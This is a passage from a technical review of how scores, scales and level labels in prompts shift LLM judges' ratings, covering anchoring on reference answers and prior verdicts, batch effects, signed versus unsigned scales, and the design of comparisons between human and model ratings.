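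Yoshida's essay ratings may already contain part of the answer. Of the 27 sequences of three examples, 18 leave out exactly one of the three example scores, six for each score. With three prompts per sequence, there are 18 prompts for each missing score, all used on the same essays. Comparing how often models give a 3 under the 18 prompts without a 3 and under the other 36 would be a first test of whether they neglect a missing level. The test would be imperfect because when one score is missing, another appears twice, and GPT-3.5 also reacted to which score came last.

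## LLM judges: other scores that appear in the prompt

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the example ratings to show a model how to rate. An LLM judge's ratings can also change because of scores in its prompt that nobody meant as a guide to the whole scale, such as the score of a reference answer, the verdict on an earlier draft, or the ratings the judge has just given to other items.

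### A reference answer with a score

Many judge prompts include a reference answer to the same question for the judge to use as a comparison. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, began studying the scores in such prompts after an unexpected result with a financial advice assistant. When they added a single example for one score level to the judge's prompt, the scores of unrelated answers shifted.

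Their experiment started from a prompt with labels for levels 1 to 5 in ascending order and no reference answer. They then changed one part at a time:

- They put the level labels in descending or random order.
- They renamed the levels with letters (E to A) or Roman numerals.
- They added a reference answer with a score of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5.

Five judges rated 2,780 responses from BiGGen Bench and 2,001 from FLASK, two collections that come with human ratings. The table shows how many scores differed from those under the starting prompt. Each range covers both collections.

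| Judge | Labels reordered | Levels renamed | Reference answer scored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23–25% | 16–18% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22–33% | 18–20% | 39–45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26–30% | 24–29% | 38–45% |
| Qwen3-8B | 32–46% | 28–34% | 36–41% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27–33% | 22–26% | 35–49% |

The reference answer changed the most scores in every case except Qwen3-8B with descending labels on BiGGen Bench. It also produced larger changes. When GPT-4o changed a score on FLASK, the change averaged 1.6 levels with the reference answer and about 1.2 with the other prompts.

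Reordering or renaming the levels changed the overall distribution of scores little, except with Qwen3-8B. The score given to the reference answer had a stronger effect. When it was between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models tended to give scores close to it. When it was 5, their scores did not cluster near 5, and the judges' scores agreed with human ratings about as well as under any other prompt, or better. Li and colleagues therefore recommend using only reference answers with full marks.

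The percentages in the last column combine the effect of the number 5 with the effect of reading a good answer, because the starting prompt had no reference answer. Some of the changed scores were improvements. In the comparison between reference scores, the text also changed along with the number, because GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o produced new reference answers for levels 1 to 4, with one model writing and the other checking that the answer fitted the level. To isolate the effect of the number, one would have to keep the same answer and change only its score.

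A full-mark answer may work better because other answers can fall short of it by different amounts, so the judge can still use the whole scale. A mediocre answer helps less in telling a 4 from a 5. A pull toward 5 would also be hard to notice in DeepSeek-V3, which gave more than half the responses a 5 even without a reference answer.

### An earlier verdict on the same item

Some systems have a model revise a text until a judge accepts it, and the judge's prompt may then record how the previous draft scored. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested the effect of such a record with three prompts:

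- The plain prompt contained the task, the text and the scoring criteria.
- The revision prompt added that the text was a revision.
- The full-metadata prompt also gave an attempt number and a prior score.

The judges scored texts from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as acceptance. Each text stayed the same under all three prompts. The prior score was a random number below 3.99, so it always implied rejection and carried no information about the text's quality, but nothing in the prompts indicated that it was random.

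Eight judges rated 20 texts, five each from summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions. GPT-5.2 wrote the texts to be competent but not exceptional. Each judge rated every text 100 times per prompt at each of four temperatures. The table compares the full-metadata prompt with the plain one. Cohen's d is the difference between the average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

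| Judge | Change in average score | Cohen's d | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.51 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | −0.02 | +4.2 |

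For every judge except Llama-3.1-8B, the 95% confidence interval for the change in score lies below zero. The size of the effect is less certain because there were only 20 texts; Claude's interval, for example, runs from −1.14 to −0.25. The effect was much weaker for code review (−0.05 on average) than for the other three task types (−0.28 to −0.34).

Comparing the revision prompt with the plain prompt shows the effect of calling the text a revision, and comparing the full-metadata prompt with the plain prompt shows the effect of the whole record. The full-metadata prompt differs from the revision prompt in its attempt number and layout as well as the prior score, as Kapetanovic and colleagues point out, so comparing those two doesn't isolate the effect of the score. That would take a prompt with the same layout and attempt number as the full-metadata prompt but an irrelevant number in place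 of the score.

Another comparison does isolate the effect of the prior score's size. If judges anchor on the prior score, they should rate the same text higher when that score is 3.9 than when it is 1.0. The researchers checked this closely for GPT-4.1 on two texts and got different results. For a summary, the rating rose by 0.27 for each extra point of prior score, or by about 0.8 between 1.0 and 3.9. For a piece of creative writing, the average rating fell from 5.00 with the plain prompt to 4.80 with the revision prompt and 4.36 with full metadata. The probability that the rating began with a 4 rose from 7% to 100% and was practically the same whichever prior score the prompt showed.

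The summary result looks like anchoring on a number, while the creative-writing result looks more like a response to being told that the text had failed before. Both explanations predict lower ratings in the main experiment, because every prior score was failing. Testing prior scores above 4 would help separate them, since a judge that anchors should then give higher ratings to texts it would otherwise have rated below 4. An earlier verdict can also raise a rating. In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026), feedback from a reader or a previous judge raised scores in every configuration.

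A test with labels instead of scores gives clearer evidence that judges move toward the particular verdict they see. GPT-4.1 sorted 219 marketing messages into three classes (compliant, drifting and prohibited), with or without a record of an earlier label. The researchers picked that label at random from the two wrong ones. Showing it lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5% and raised agreement with the wrong label from 11.4% to 18.7%. This rise in agreement accounts for nearly all of the lost accuracy, whereas general confusion should have split the new errors between the two wrong labels.

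On another 222 messages, which an older classifier had labelled wrongly, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% when it did not see the old label and 11.3% when it did. Telling it only that this was a second review had almost no effect (23.0% corrected).

### Which remedies worked

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two additions to GPT-4.1's prompt. One was an instruction to work through each criterion before scoring, and the other was a warning to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata. Each table cell gives the figure without the record first, then the figure with it.

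| Prompt | Average score of one summary | Accuracy on 219 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.25 → 3.82 | 76.3% → 68.5% |
| Reasoning by criterion | 4.46 → 3.83 | 68.0% → 62.6% |
| Warning | 4.50 → 4.04 | 74.4% → 74.4% |

With the warning, the size of the prior score no longer affected the rating of the summary. But the record still lowered the rating by 0.46 points, about as much as without the warning (0.43). The warning also raised the rating when the prompt contained no record, which is why the rating with the record was 4.04 with the warning and 3.82 without it. Reasoning made the drop caused by the record larger.

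The warning worked better on the messages, where the record no longer reduced accuracy. But 7 of 163 correct labels still changed to the wrong label shown in the prompt, compared with 17 of 167 without the warning. Reasoning didn't clearly help there either. The score test used only one text, so it can't show that warnings generally fail for scores. Leaving the earlier verdict out of the prompt is safer, and loses nothing when the judge doesn't need it.

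### Other items in the same prompt

To save money, people often ask a judge to rate many items in one prompt. When the judge rates the twelfth item, it has already read the others and written eleven ratings. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) measured how much this affects the ratings. Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters rated 2,000 social-media comments for harm, 2,000 student answers for correctness and 2,000 reviews for their number of stars. The models rated each item both alone and in random batches of 25.

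The researchers mainly counted how often a decision changed, such as whether a comment's score reached the level that counts as harmful. Putting the same comments and student answers into new random batches changed 11% to 22% of the decisions. Renaming the items or rewording the instruction changed at most 8.4%. For four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, new batches changed 6% to 15%. One model gave a student's answer the grade "correct" with a probability of 0.97 when the answer was graded alone. In three batches, it graded the same answer "partially correct" twice and "correct" once.

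An ordinary accuracy check would have missed most of this. The researchers measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Batching changed AUROC by between −0.033 and +0.010 compared with rating items alone, because changes for the better and worse largely cancelled out. Clear-cut items were also less affected. Putting a review in a new batch changed its star rating in 16% to 21% of cases, but moved it across the line between three and four stars in only 3% to 4%.

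Most of the effect came from the order of the other items and from the item's own position. Which items shared the batch mattered less, but repeated rating did not fully remove this influence. When the researchers rated each batch in nine different orders and took the majority decision, 52% to 60% of the differences between batches remained. Even the majority over fifteen different batches disagreed with the decision on the item alone in 8% to 18% of cases. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, the batch majority was right more often than the decision on the item alone, matching the human label on more than half of the disputed items.

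Xie and Alanwar tested whether the earlier ratings mattered by editing the judge's output just before it rated a target item. Replacing those ratings with ratings from another batch, with every text unchanged, changed 7% to 23% of decisions. Replacing the other items' texts but keeping the ratings changed 9% to 26%. The judge's decisions therefore depend on both the other items' texts and their ratings.

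### Toward or away from the other ratings?

Xie and Alanwar report how many decisions changed, but not whether they moved toward or away from the other ratings. Other studies have found shifts in both directions.

Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, found that decisions shifted away from the preceding decision. Three LLM judges each accepted or rejected the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance.

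Part of this gap could be arithmetic. Suppose a judge always accepts the same 20 of the 30 proposals. After an acceptance, 19 of the remaining 29 are acceptable (65.5%), and after a rejection, 20 of 29 are (69.0%). This produces a gap of 3.4 percentage points even if the judge ignores its earlier decisions. But Li and Ding also fitted a model that accounts for the quality of each proposal, and for all three judges, an acceptance still lowered the chance of another acceptance.

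*AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) used a more direct design. Models rated the relevance of documents to a search from 0 to 3. They rated the same documents, whose true rating was 2, after either irrelevant documents (0) or highly relevant ones (3). According to Xie and Alanwar, the models judged these documents less relevant after highly relevant ones, which is a contrast effect as in Parducci's theory.

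In *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), twelve models gave yes-or-no verdicts on code, comments and meals, either in a new conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers. When about 90% of the earlier answers were the same, the verdict shifted toward that answer by about five percentage points on average (d = −0.17). Five earlier answers had as much effect as fifty. The shift was about twice as large for items on which the model was already uncertain. The reported d is negative, but the paper's formula would make it positive for a shift toward the earlier answers, so the direction given here is based on Temkit's description of the results.

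The studies' results may differ because earlier texts and earlier verdicts can shift the next verdict in opposite directions. In Temkit's test, when most of the earlier answers were "no", most of the earlier items were bad. Comparing the next item with them should make it look better, while repeating the usual answer should lead to another "no". The small net shift suggests that repetition had a slightly stronger effect. Li and Ding's random orders mixed good and bad proposals, so there was less of a one-sided pattern to repeat. Editing the earlier verdicts, as Xie and Alanwar did, and recording the direction of each change would test this explanation.

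Randomizing the order and averaging the results only partly solves the problem. Li and Ding show that this can identify the best single item but can misstate the difference between two groups of items, no matter how many batches one runs. Using a separate prompt for each item avoids the problem and may not cost much more, because many providers charge less for instructions they have recently processed. If the instructions are 1,000 tokens at a tenth of the normal price and each item is 100 tokens, a separate prompt costs the same as 200 tokens at the normal price. In a batch of 25 without the discount, each item costs the same as 140.

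### One scored example on purpose

An example with a score can also be included to try to make a judge more consistent, which *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* calls calibration. In the paper's test, GPT-5.4 rated four answers to each of about 1,750 questions from 1 to 10, with a separate prompt for each answer. It succeeded on a question only if the correct answer scored higher than the other three, so a tie for first place counted as a failure.

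The calibration prompt added another question, an answer to it, and the score that GPT-5.4 had given that answer. The study compared four variants, using either one rating per answer or the average of eight:

| Example in the prompt | Success with one rating | Success with eight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| High: a correct answer | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Low: an incorrect answer | 73.8% | 81.7% |
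| Both: one of each | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| Cross-category: from another subject area | 72.4% | 81.7% |

With one rating, the examples raised the success rate by 0.7 to 2.1 points. The margin of error on the baseline is about 2.1 points, so the ranking of the variants may be due to chance. An example from another subject did as well as a correct answer from the same subject, which suggests that any benefit came from showing how to use the scale rather than from matching the subject. With eight ratings, the benefit disappeared. A single sentence about what to look for, such as valid reasoning in mathematics, added 3.0 points with one rating and 2.1 with eight.

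The researchers think averaging had already removed the noise that the example would have reduced. Ties may be part of the explanation, since they occurred on 20.4% of questions with one rating but only 4.5% with eight. If the example led GPT-5.4 to use more levels, it would have broken some ties, which would help mainly with single ratings. Counting how often the judge gave each score would test this.

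### Bias or calibration?

In all of these experiments, a score in the prompt can shift the judge's ratings, but the experiments measure the effect differently. In the calibration test, all four answers to a question shared the same example. If the example had lowered every score by one point, the same answer would still have scored highest, and the success rate would not have changed. Kapetanovic and colleagues measured the average score, so they would have counted the same shift as a bias.

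Whether a score is a useful guide depends on whether it is correct and relevant to the item, and whether every item being compared comes with the same information.

| Score in the prompt | Correct? | Relevant? | Same for all compared items? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | Supplied with the data or checked by a model | Yes, it answers the same question | Yes, for answers to one question |
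| Prior score of a revision | No, it was random | Only if the drafts are similar | No, first drafts have none |
| Other ratings in a batch | Unchecked | Only for comparison | No, they vary with order and batch |
| Calibration example | Unchecked rating by the same model | As a guide to the scale | Yes, for all four answers |

Suppose GPT-4.1 would give two texts 4.2 each, but the prompt for one of them includes a failing prior score. If that score lowers the text's rating by 0.41, the average effect, the text gets 3.79 and fails while the other passes. Including the same prior score for both texts would make their ranking fair, but both could then fall below a fixed passing threshold.

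A correct score can help. Kapetanovic and colleagues note that earlier scores can help human raters whose own ratings are noisy. But a score can meet all three conditions and still distort how a judge uses the scale. Li and colleagues' reference answers for levels 1 to 4 met all three: they answered the right question, had passed a check against the level labels, and were the same for every answer to that question. Three of the five judges still gave too many scores close to the one they saw.

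## Text scoring: changing the range, sign and labels of the scale

A prompt with no example ratings and no stray scores still contains numbers, because it has to state the scale. Researchers who measure the same thing often choose different scales. For example, some score toxic comments from 0 to 1 and others from 1 to 5. This choice affects a model's ratings a good deal, even after the scores are converted to a common range, so the model is not simply translating a fixed judgment into the numbers on the scale.

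### Sixteen scales for the same texts

Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five models score three sets of texts:

- 1,700 sentences from US news articles, scored for political leaning from left to right
- 5,000 film reviews, scored for sentiment from negative to positive
- 5,000 comments on news sites, scored for toxicity from none to extreme

The models scored every text on 16 scales, which combined two formats (whole numbers only, or decimals allowed), four lengths (3, 5, 11 or 21 points) and two ranges (signed or unsigned). The signed scales ran from −1 to +1, −2 to +2, −5 to +5 and −10 to +10. The unsigned scales ran from 1 to 3, 1 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 20. The prompts labelled the scales but included no example ratings.

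To compare the scales, the researchers converted every rating to a common range from 0 to 1:

common score = (rating − lowest level) / (highest level − lowest level)

A 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes (4 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.75. A +1 on a scale from −2 to +2 also becomes 0.75, and a 6 on a scale from 0 to 10 becomes 0.6.

Jo and colleagues use the term "scale sensitivity" for changes in a score that result from the scale alone, and they measure it in two ways. Numerical sensitivity is the average distance between a text's scores on two scales, after both are converted to a common range. Semantic sensitivity is the share of texts whose category changes between the two scales, with the common range divided into equal thirds (low, middle and high). For example, if a text gets a 4 on a 1–5 scale and a 6 on a 0–10 scale, its score moves by 0.15 on the common range and its category changes from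 high to middle.

The researchers compared only the 40 pairs of scales that differ in a single respect. The table shows the averages over all tasks, prompts and models.

| What changes | Example | Average movement | Texts in another category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Decimals allowed → whole numbers only | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Range | −2 to +2 → −5 to +5 | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Sign | 1 to 5 → −2 to +2 | 0.085 | 20.3% |

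A single change to the scale therefore shifts scores by about a tenth of the range and moves about one in five texts into a different category.

Some of this movement is unavoidable, because a short scale forces the model to round. Suppose a model's judgments are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it rounds each to the nearest level. With three levels, rounding moves the scores by 0.125 on average and puts 17% of texts in another category. Jo and colleagues found a similar movement, 0.146, when they switched between decimals and whole numbers on 3-point scales. With 21 levels, rounding would move scores by about 0.013 and change the category of fewer than 2% of texts. But scores on the 21-point scales moved by 0.078, and 18% to 20% of texts changed category at every scale length.

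Rounding thus explains little of the effect on long scales. Labels may explain more, because the whole-number prompts also named levels in between, such as "slightly" or "strongly", while the other prompts defined only the two ends and the middle. Chance must also contribute, because the three open models sampled their answers at a temperature of 1 and the two measures don't subtract the changes that repeating the same prompt would produce.

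### Toxicity and negative numbers

How often texts changed category depended most on the task. Depending on which feature of the scale changed, 29% to 40% of the toxicity scores moved to another category, compared with 13% to 15% for political leaning and 8% to 10% for sentiment.

Negative numbers had an especially strong effect on toxicity ratings. On scales that allowed decimals, the models put 47% to 52% of the comments in the high category when the scale was signed, but only 12% to 22% when it was unsigned. The difference is too large and consistent to be chance. Jo and colleagues think the models treated 0 as "not toxic", even on scales where the lowest level was negative. A model that does this on a scale from −5 to +5 leaves the lower half unused. It might give a mildly toxic comment a +2, which converts to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 and counts as highly toxic.

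This apparently went against the prompt, which told the models to give the lowest score to a text with no toxicity. People make a similar mistake. In a 1991 survey experiment by Schwarz and colleagues, respondents chose the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to +5 than when it ran from 0 to 10, although the end labels were the same.

Political leaning and sentiment both have opposite poles with a neutral point between them, so a signed scale suits them. Toxicity runs from none to a lot and has no opposite, so Jo and colleagues recommend unsigned scales for such properties. Toxicity was the only such property tested, so the difference between the tasks could have other causes. Still, the jump in high scores on signed scales supports the advice.

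The choice of scale also affected agreement with existing labels. For political leaning, agreement (measured by macro-F1) differed by 0.09 to 0.23 between the best and worst scale for the same model and prompt. On whole-number scales, agreement fell from 0.58 with 3 points to 0.48 with 21. The conversion may partly explain this drop. If a sentence seems to lean slightly right, a model has to choose between "neutral" and "right" on a 3-point scale, but on a scale from −10 to +10 it can answer +3, which converts to 0.65 and counts as neutral. The labels are also a rough standard, because they describe the outlet that published a sentence rather than the sentence itself.

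### A detailed rubric did not help

Each model scored the texts with a plain prompt and with one that added a rubric. For toxicity, the rubric covered hate and harassment, identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats, and described weak, moderate and strong evidence of each. The model scored these five dimensions before giving an overall score.

The rubric barely changed scale sensitivity. Both measures stayed within 0.007 of their plain-prompt values for format, range and sign. For political leaning, the rubric lowered agreement with the labels from 0.56 to 0.51.

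In a standard account of how people answer survey questions, as Vera Pichardo summarises it, respondents understand the question, recall relevant information, form a judgment, and then map that judgment onto the scale. A rubric mainly helps with forming the judgment, so it should have steadied the scores if vague criteria had made them unstable. The result suggests that the main cause is not vague criteria but the last step, mapping the judgment onto the scale.

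This is an argument by elimination, but the rubric also changed the last step, in which the model turns a judgment into a number. The rubric asked for five extra scores on the same scale, so the model had to do this six times instead of once. A model that treats 0 as "not toxic" would probably treat 0 the same way when scoring insults and threats, and then give a matching overall score.

Example ratings would affect the last step more directly, because they tie specific texts to numbers. Jo and colleagues left them out because the choice and order of examples would also have influenced the scores. One could extend their experiment by showing the same few example texts with every scale and converting only their ratings. A comment with a common score of 0.75 would be rated 4 on the scale from 1 to 5 and +1 on the scale from −2 to +2. If the scores then agreed better across scales, this would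 be good evidence that the problem is in the mapping. Thieffry and Martinc's readability test gives some reason to expect this, since examples there improved the placement of texts on an 11-level scale without improving their order.

More reasoning helped only slightly. The researchers ran every model at its lowest reasoning level in the main experiment, then repeated the experiment with the three open models at two higher levels. Between the lowest and highest levels, the average movement fell by 0.016 for changes of sign, 0.009 for format and 0.006 for range. The share of texts that changed category fell by 2.6 percentage points for sign and 1.1 for format, and did not clearly change for range. For Qwen3.8 27B, the share for range rose from 19.1% to 22.0%.

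The five models behaved similarly. Qwen3.8 27B was the most sensitive to the scale and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite the least, with GPT 5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash in between. Model choice explained 1.3% of the variation in how often texts changed category, while the task explained 58.9%.

### Same number of levels, different numbers

Changing the range usually changes the number of levels too, but *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fujinuma, 2025) kept five levels and changed only the numbers. Small open models rated the coherence of 1,600 news summaries on scales from 0 to 4, 1 to 5, 2 to 6 and 3 to 7. The table shows the Spearman correlation with human ratings.

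| Scale | Qwen-2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| 3 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

Adding a constant to every rating does not change the order of the summaries, so a model that used the four scales equally well would have the same correlation on all of them, apart from noise. Qwen did best on the usual 1-to-5 scale, which was probably the most common in its training data, but Llama did best on 3 to 7.

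Part of the problem seems to be a bias toward certain digits. The smaller Qwen models favoured 2 both on the scale from 0 to 4, where it is the middle level, and on the scale from 2 to 6, where it is the lowest. The result on the 2 to 6 scale is less certain because the study counted every unreadable answer as the lowest score. The result on the 0 to 4 scale is more convincing because it comes directly from the model's probabilities for its first output token.

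Fujinuma reduced the effect by subtracting the preferences of a smaller model from the same family:

corrected score(y) = log p_large(y) − λ × log p_small(y)

The constant λ sets the strength of the correction. The smaller model tends to produce the same numbers as the larger one but is bad at judging summaries, so the subtraction removes more of the larger model's bias than of its ability to judge. The correlation of Qwen-2.5-14B rose from 0.31 to 0.43 on the scale from 2 to 6, and its average over the four scales rose from 0.39 to 0.44. Asato and colleagues pursued the same aim using random numbers instead of a second model.

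Larger and newer models also adapt poorly to unusual ranges, at least when they rate their own confidence. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to answer questions and state how sure they were. On a scale from 0 to 100, the middle 90% of GPT-5.2's ratings covered about 12 points. On a scale from 60 to 100, they covered only about 3 points, a smaller share of the range, because the ratings crowded closer to the top. The ratings also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

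Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20, which separated right answers from wrong ones better than 0 to 100 for every model. The gains were modest (from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 on a measure where 1 is ideal). The measure depends on a fixed cutoff for high confidence, such as 0.9 of the range. Only one level exceeds that cutoff on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with ten on a scale from 0 to 100. Some differences between scales may therefore come from where the cutoff falls.

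### People and models on a scale from 0 to 5

These results do not show which scale brings models' ratings closest to people's. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared the ranges 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Twelve graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated 150 items on each. The items came in equal numbers from six collections, covering tasks such as rating sentence similarity, statement toxicity and summary quality. Raters could use fractions on every scale, such as 3.7 out of 5, so the shorter ranges did not force coarser ratings. The students rated the same items on different scales about a week or more apart.

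The researchers measured agreement between the average human rating and the average model rating with the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = variation between items / (variation between items + variation between raters + random error)

Unlike an ordinary correlation, the intraclass correlation (ICC) falls when one rater is consistently harsher than another. Suppose people rate ten items 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, and a model rates each item one level lower. The ordinary correlation is 1, but the ICC is 0.82.

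| Scale | All people and models | Six men and models | Six women and models | Average difference (share of range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.839 | 0.831 | 0.111 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.751 | 0.805 | 0.122 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.832 | 0.818 | 0.115 |

Overall, agreement with people was highest on the 0-to-5 scale, but the lead over 0 to 100 was small and did not hold for every model. Gemini and Mistral agreed with people slightly better on 0 to 100, and Llama did equally well on both. By task, agreement was highest on 0 to 10 for open-ended answers and on 0 to 100 for sentence similarity. Gemini's agreement on the 0-to-100 scale ranged from 0.704 to 0.784 depending on its temperature, a larger difference than between any two scales in the overall results.

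The drop in agreement between the people and the models is larger on the 0-to-10 scale, but the people may have caused more of it than the models did. The models agreed with each other slightly better on 0 to 10 than on the other scales. The women agreed with each other about as well on 0 to 10 as on 0 to 5 (0.932 and 0.933), while agreement among the men fell from 0.904 to 0.836. Agreement with the models fell by 0.088 for the men and 0.026 for the women. If the models had caused the drop, it should have been about the same for both groups. A few men who used the 0-to-10 scale differently from the others could explain most of it.

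Li, Zhao and colleagues also measured how closely each model's scores agreed across the three scales. The average ICC was 0.95 for toxicity but only 0.74 for open-ended answers. This seems to contradict Jo and colleagues, who found toxicity the most sensitive task. However, all three scales here start at 0, so no model had to interpret negative numbers. The studies also used different measures, and the ICC is high when items differ widely, even if individual scores move somewhat.

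### More levels for ranking search results

More scale levels can improve rankings by breaking ties. In *Likert or Not*, Godfrey, Nie and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rate the relevance of up to 100 search results per query on scales with 2, 3, 5, 7 or 11 levels, then sorted the results by rating. They measured the quality of the top ten with NDCG@10, which is 1 when the most relevant results come first. The average NDCG@10 over ten public datasets rose from 0.53 with two levels to 0.56 with three and 0.57 with five, then stayed about the same.

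On one dataset, Touché, the score fell instead, from 0.43 with two levels to 0.36 with eleven. The task there is to find good arguments, and Godfrey and colleagues suspect that their general relevance prompt didn't suit it.

Finer scales also narrowed the gap between having a model rate results one at a time and having it sort a list of them. With 11 levels, sorting was significantly better in only 9 of 40 combinations of model and public dataset. Some earlier studies found a clear advantage for sorting, but they compared it with rating on a two-level scale.

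The two prompts differed in how they described the levels as well as in how many they had. The two-level prompt only distinguished relevant from not relevant, while the 11-level prompt described every level, from "completely irrelevant" to "perfect match". The extra descriptions may have helped as much as the extra levels.

### The wording of level labels

According to survey research that Vera Pichardo summarises, people answer more consistently when labels describe concrete behaviour than when they are abstract. A language model can assign different probabilities even to two labels that mean nearly the same thing.

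*Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) describes experiments from 2022 with Google's LaMDA and PaLM, which are now of historical interest. The models answered questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's values, and Johnson recorded the probability of each worded answer. The models gave "somewhat important" a higher probability than "moderately important", and gave "rather important" a low probability whatever the question. Positive answers such as "very important" also tended to get higher probabilities. Correcting for this general tendency roughly halved PaLM's probability for "very important" on a question about religion.

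As with favourite numbers, a likely reason is that some phrases are more common than others in the training text. A model may therefore leave a level unused because of its name.

The labels also affected each other. Johnson illustrates this with a question about the importance of family, where the model might give "very important" 84% and "not very important" 7%. Removing "not at all important" could lower "very important" to 75% and raise "not very important" to 15%. The removed label had hardly any probability, so removing it should leave the other shares almost unchanged.

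Replacing numbers with words does not always change the ratings much. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), models rated themselves on several dimensions, first from 1 to 10 and then with worded levels such as "to a large extent". After the researchers converted the words back to numbers, the two sets of ratings agreed strongly on all dimensions related to competence. But agreement between two complete scales doesn't show whether models choose a particular label too often. Testing that would require counting the 3s under two prompts that have the same numbers and items but differ in one label, for example "3 = somewhat important" and "3 = moderately important".

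## Comparing model ratings with human ratings: what to hold equal and what to vary

The scale alone can change a model's ratings, so a comparison between people and a model should give both the same scale and the same information about its levels, including any definitions, examples and practice items. Published comparisons do not always do this, and some leave out what the people read before rating.

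### What people and models saw

In *For GPT-4 as with Humans*, Cuneo, Graves and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 rate how natural English sentences sound on a scale from 1 to 7. The prompt labelled the two ends of the scale and contained no examples. GPT-4 rated each sentence ten times in separate calls. The human ratings came from an earlier experiment. The paper does not describe that experiment's instructions or practice items, so readers cannot check whether GPT-4 and the human raters had the same information.

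GPT-4 gave half of the questions in the study an average rating of 6 or more. A later experiment tested whether emphasizing a word in the preceding sentence makes a question sound better. The researchers analysed only the 72 questions that averaged less than 6 without the emphasis, presumably because the other ratings had little room to rise.

*Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople* (Qiu, Duan and Cai, 2024) used 2,355 sentences and laypeople's ratings from an earlier study. In the first experiment, laypeople and ChatGPT both saw a reference sentence with a score of 100 and scored other sentences relative to it. ChatGPT also got six practice sentences without scores, some normal and some garbled, and was told to act as a linguist. In the second experiment, ChatGPT rated the sentences directly from 1 to 7. Its average ratings correlated with the laypeople's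 at 0.69 in the first experiment and 0.72 in the second.

Each person rated 50 sentences in one survey, while ChatGPT rated one test sentence per session. After a few dozen sentences, a person knows how bad the worst ones are. The practice sentences may have given ChatGPT some of the same information.

In the second experiment, Qiu and colleagues found practically no difference between ChatGPT's and people's ratings of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. But they had first standardized the ratings, which gives every rater the same average and standard deviation. If a person rates three sentences 1, 4 and 7 and a model rates them 3, 4 and 5, the standardized ratings are identical. The analysis therefore could not show whether ChatGPT used a narrower part of the scale.

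Human raters and GPT-4 got different instructions in *Characterizing Similarities and Divergences in Conversational Tones in Humans and LLMs*, although Huang, van Rijn and colleagues (2024) describe the two experiments as identical in design. The task was to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly a sentence conveyed a tone such as "grateful". People first read a definition of tone, worked examples, a page about a common mistake and an explanation of the rating slider, then did two practice trials. GPT-4 got only a one-sentence definition, the scale and the item.

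In another task, people rated the similarity of two tones from 1 to 5, while GPT-4 rated it from 0 to 1. Huang and colleagues converted the human ratings to the 0 to 1 range, but this does not remove the effect that the original scale had on those ratings. The difference in scales matters less for their main analyses, which use correlations, but it would have made a comparison of how often people and GPT-4 used each level hard to interpret.

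The examples may also have affected how varied the answers were. When people and GPT-4 named the tone of a sentence in their own words, GPT-4's answers had the same entropy as about 9 equally common words, and people's answers had the same entropy as about 45. Each person had seen examples drawn at random from pools of 50, whereas GPT-4 always got the same short prompt. One model would probably give less varied answers than 955 people even if the examples had been the same, but because they differed, we can't tell how much less.

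### Four examples for one version of a model

In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) gave example ratings to one version of a model but not to the other. Both versions read about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing for treatments that never took place and either keeps quiet or reports it. They then used a scale from 1 to 6 to rate statements about his motives, such as that he wanted to help others or that he wanted to harm them.

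The version of Gemma 4 12B trained to follow instructions got no examples. The pre-trained version, a base model, got four from an unrelated survey:

- The sun rises in the east: 6.
- Cars are usually made of paper: 1.
- Most people in a big city prefer trains to cars: 4.
- A neighbour lent his ladder to annoy the family: 2.

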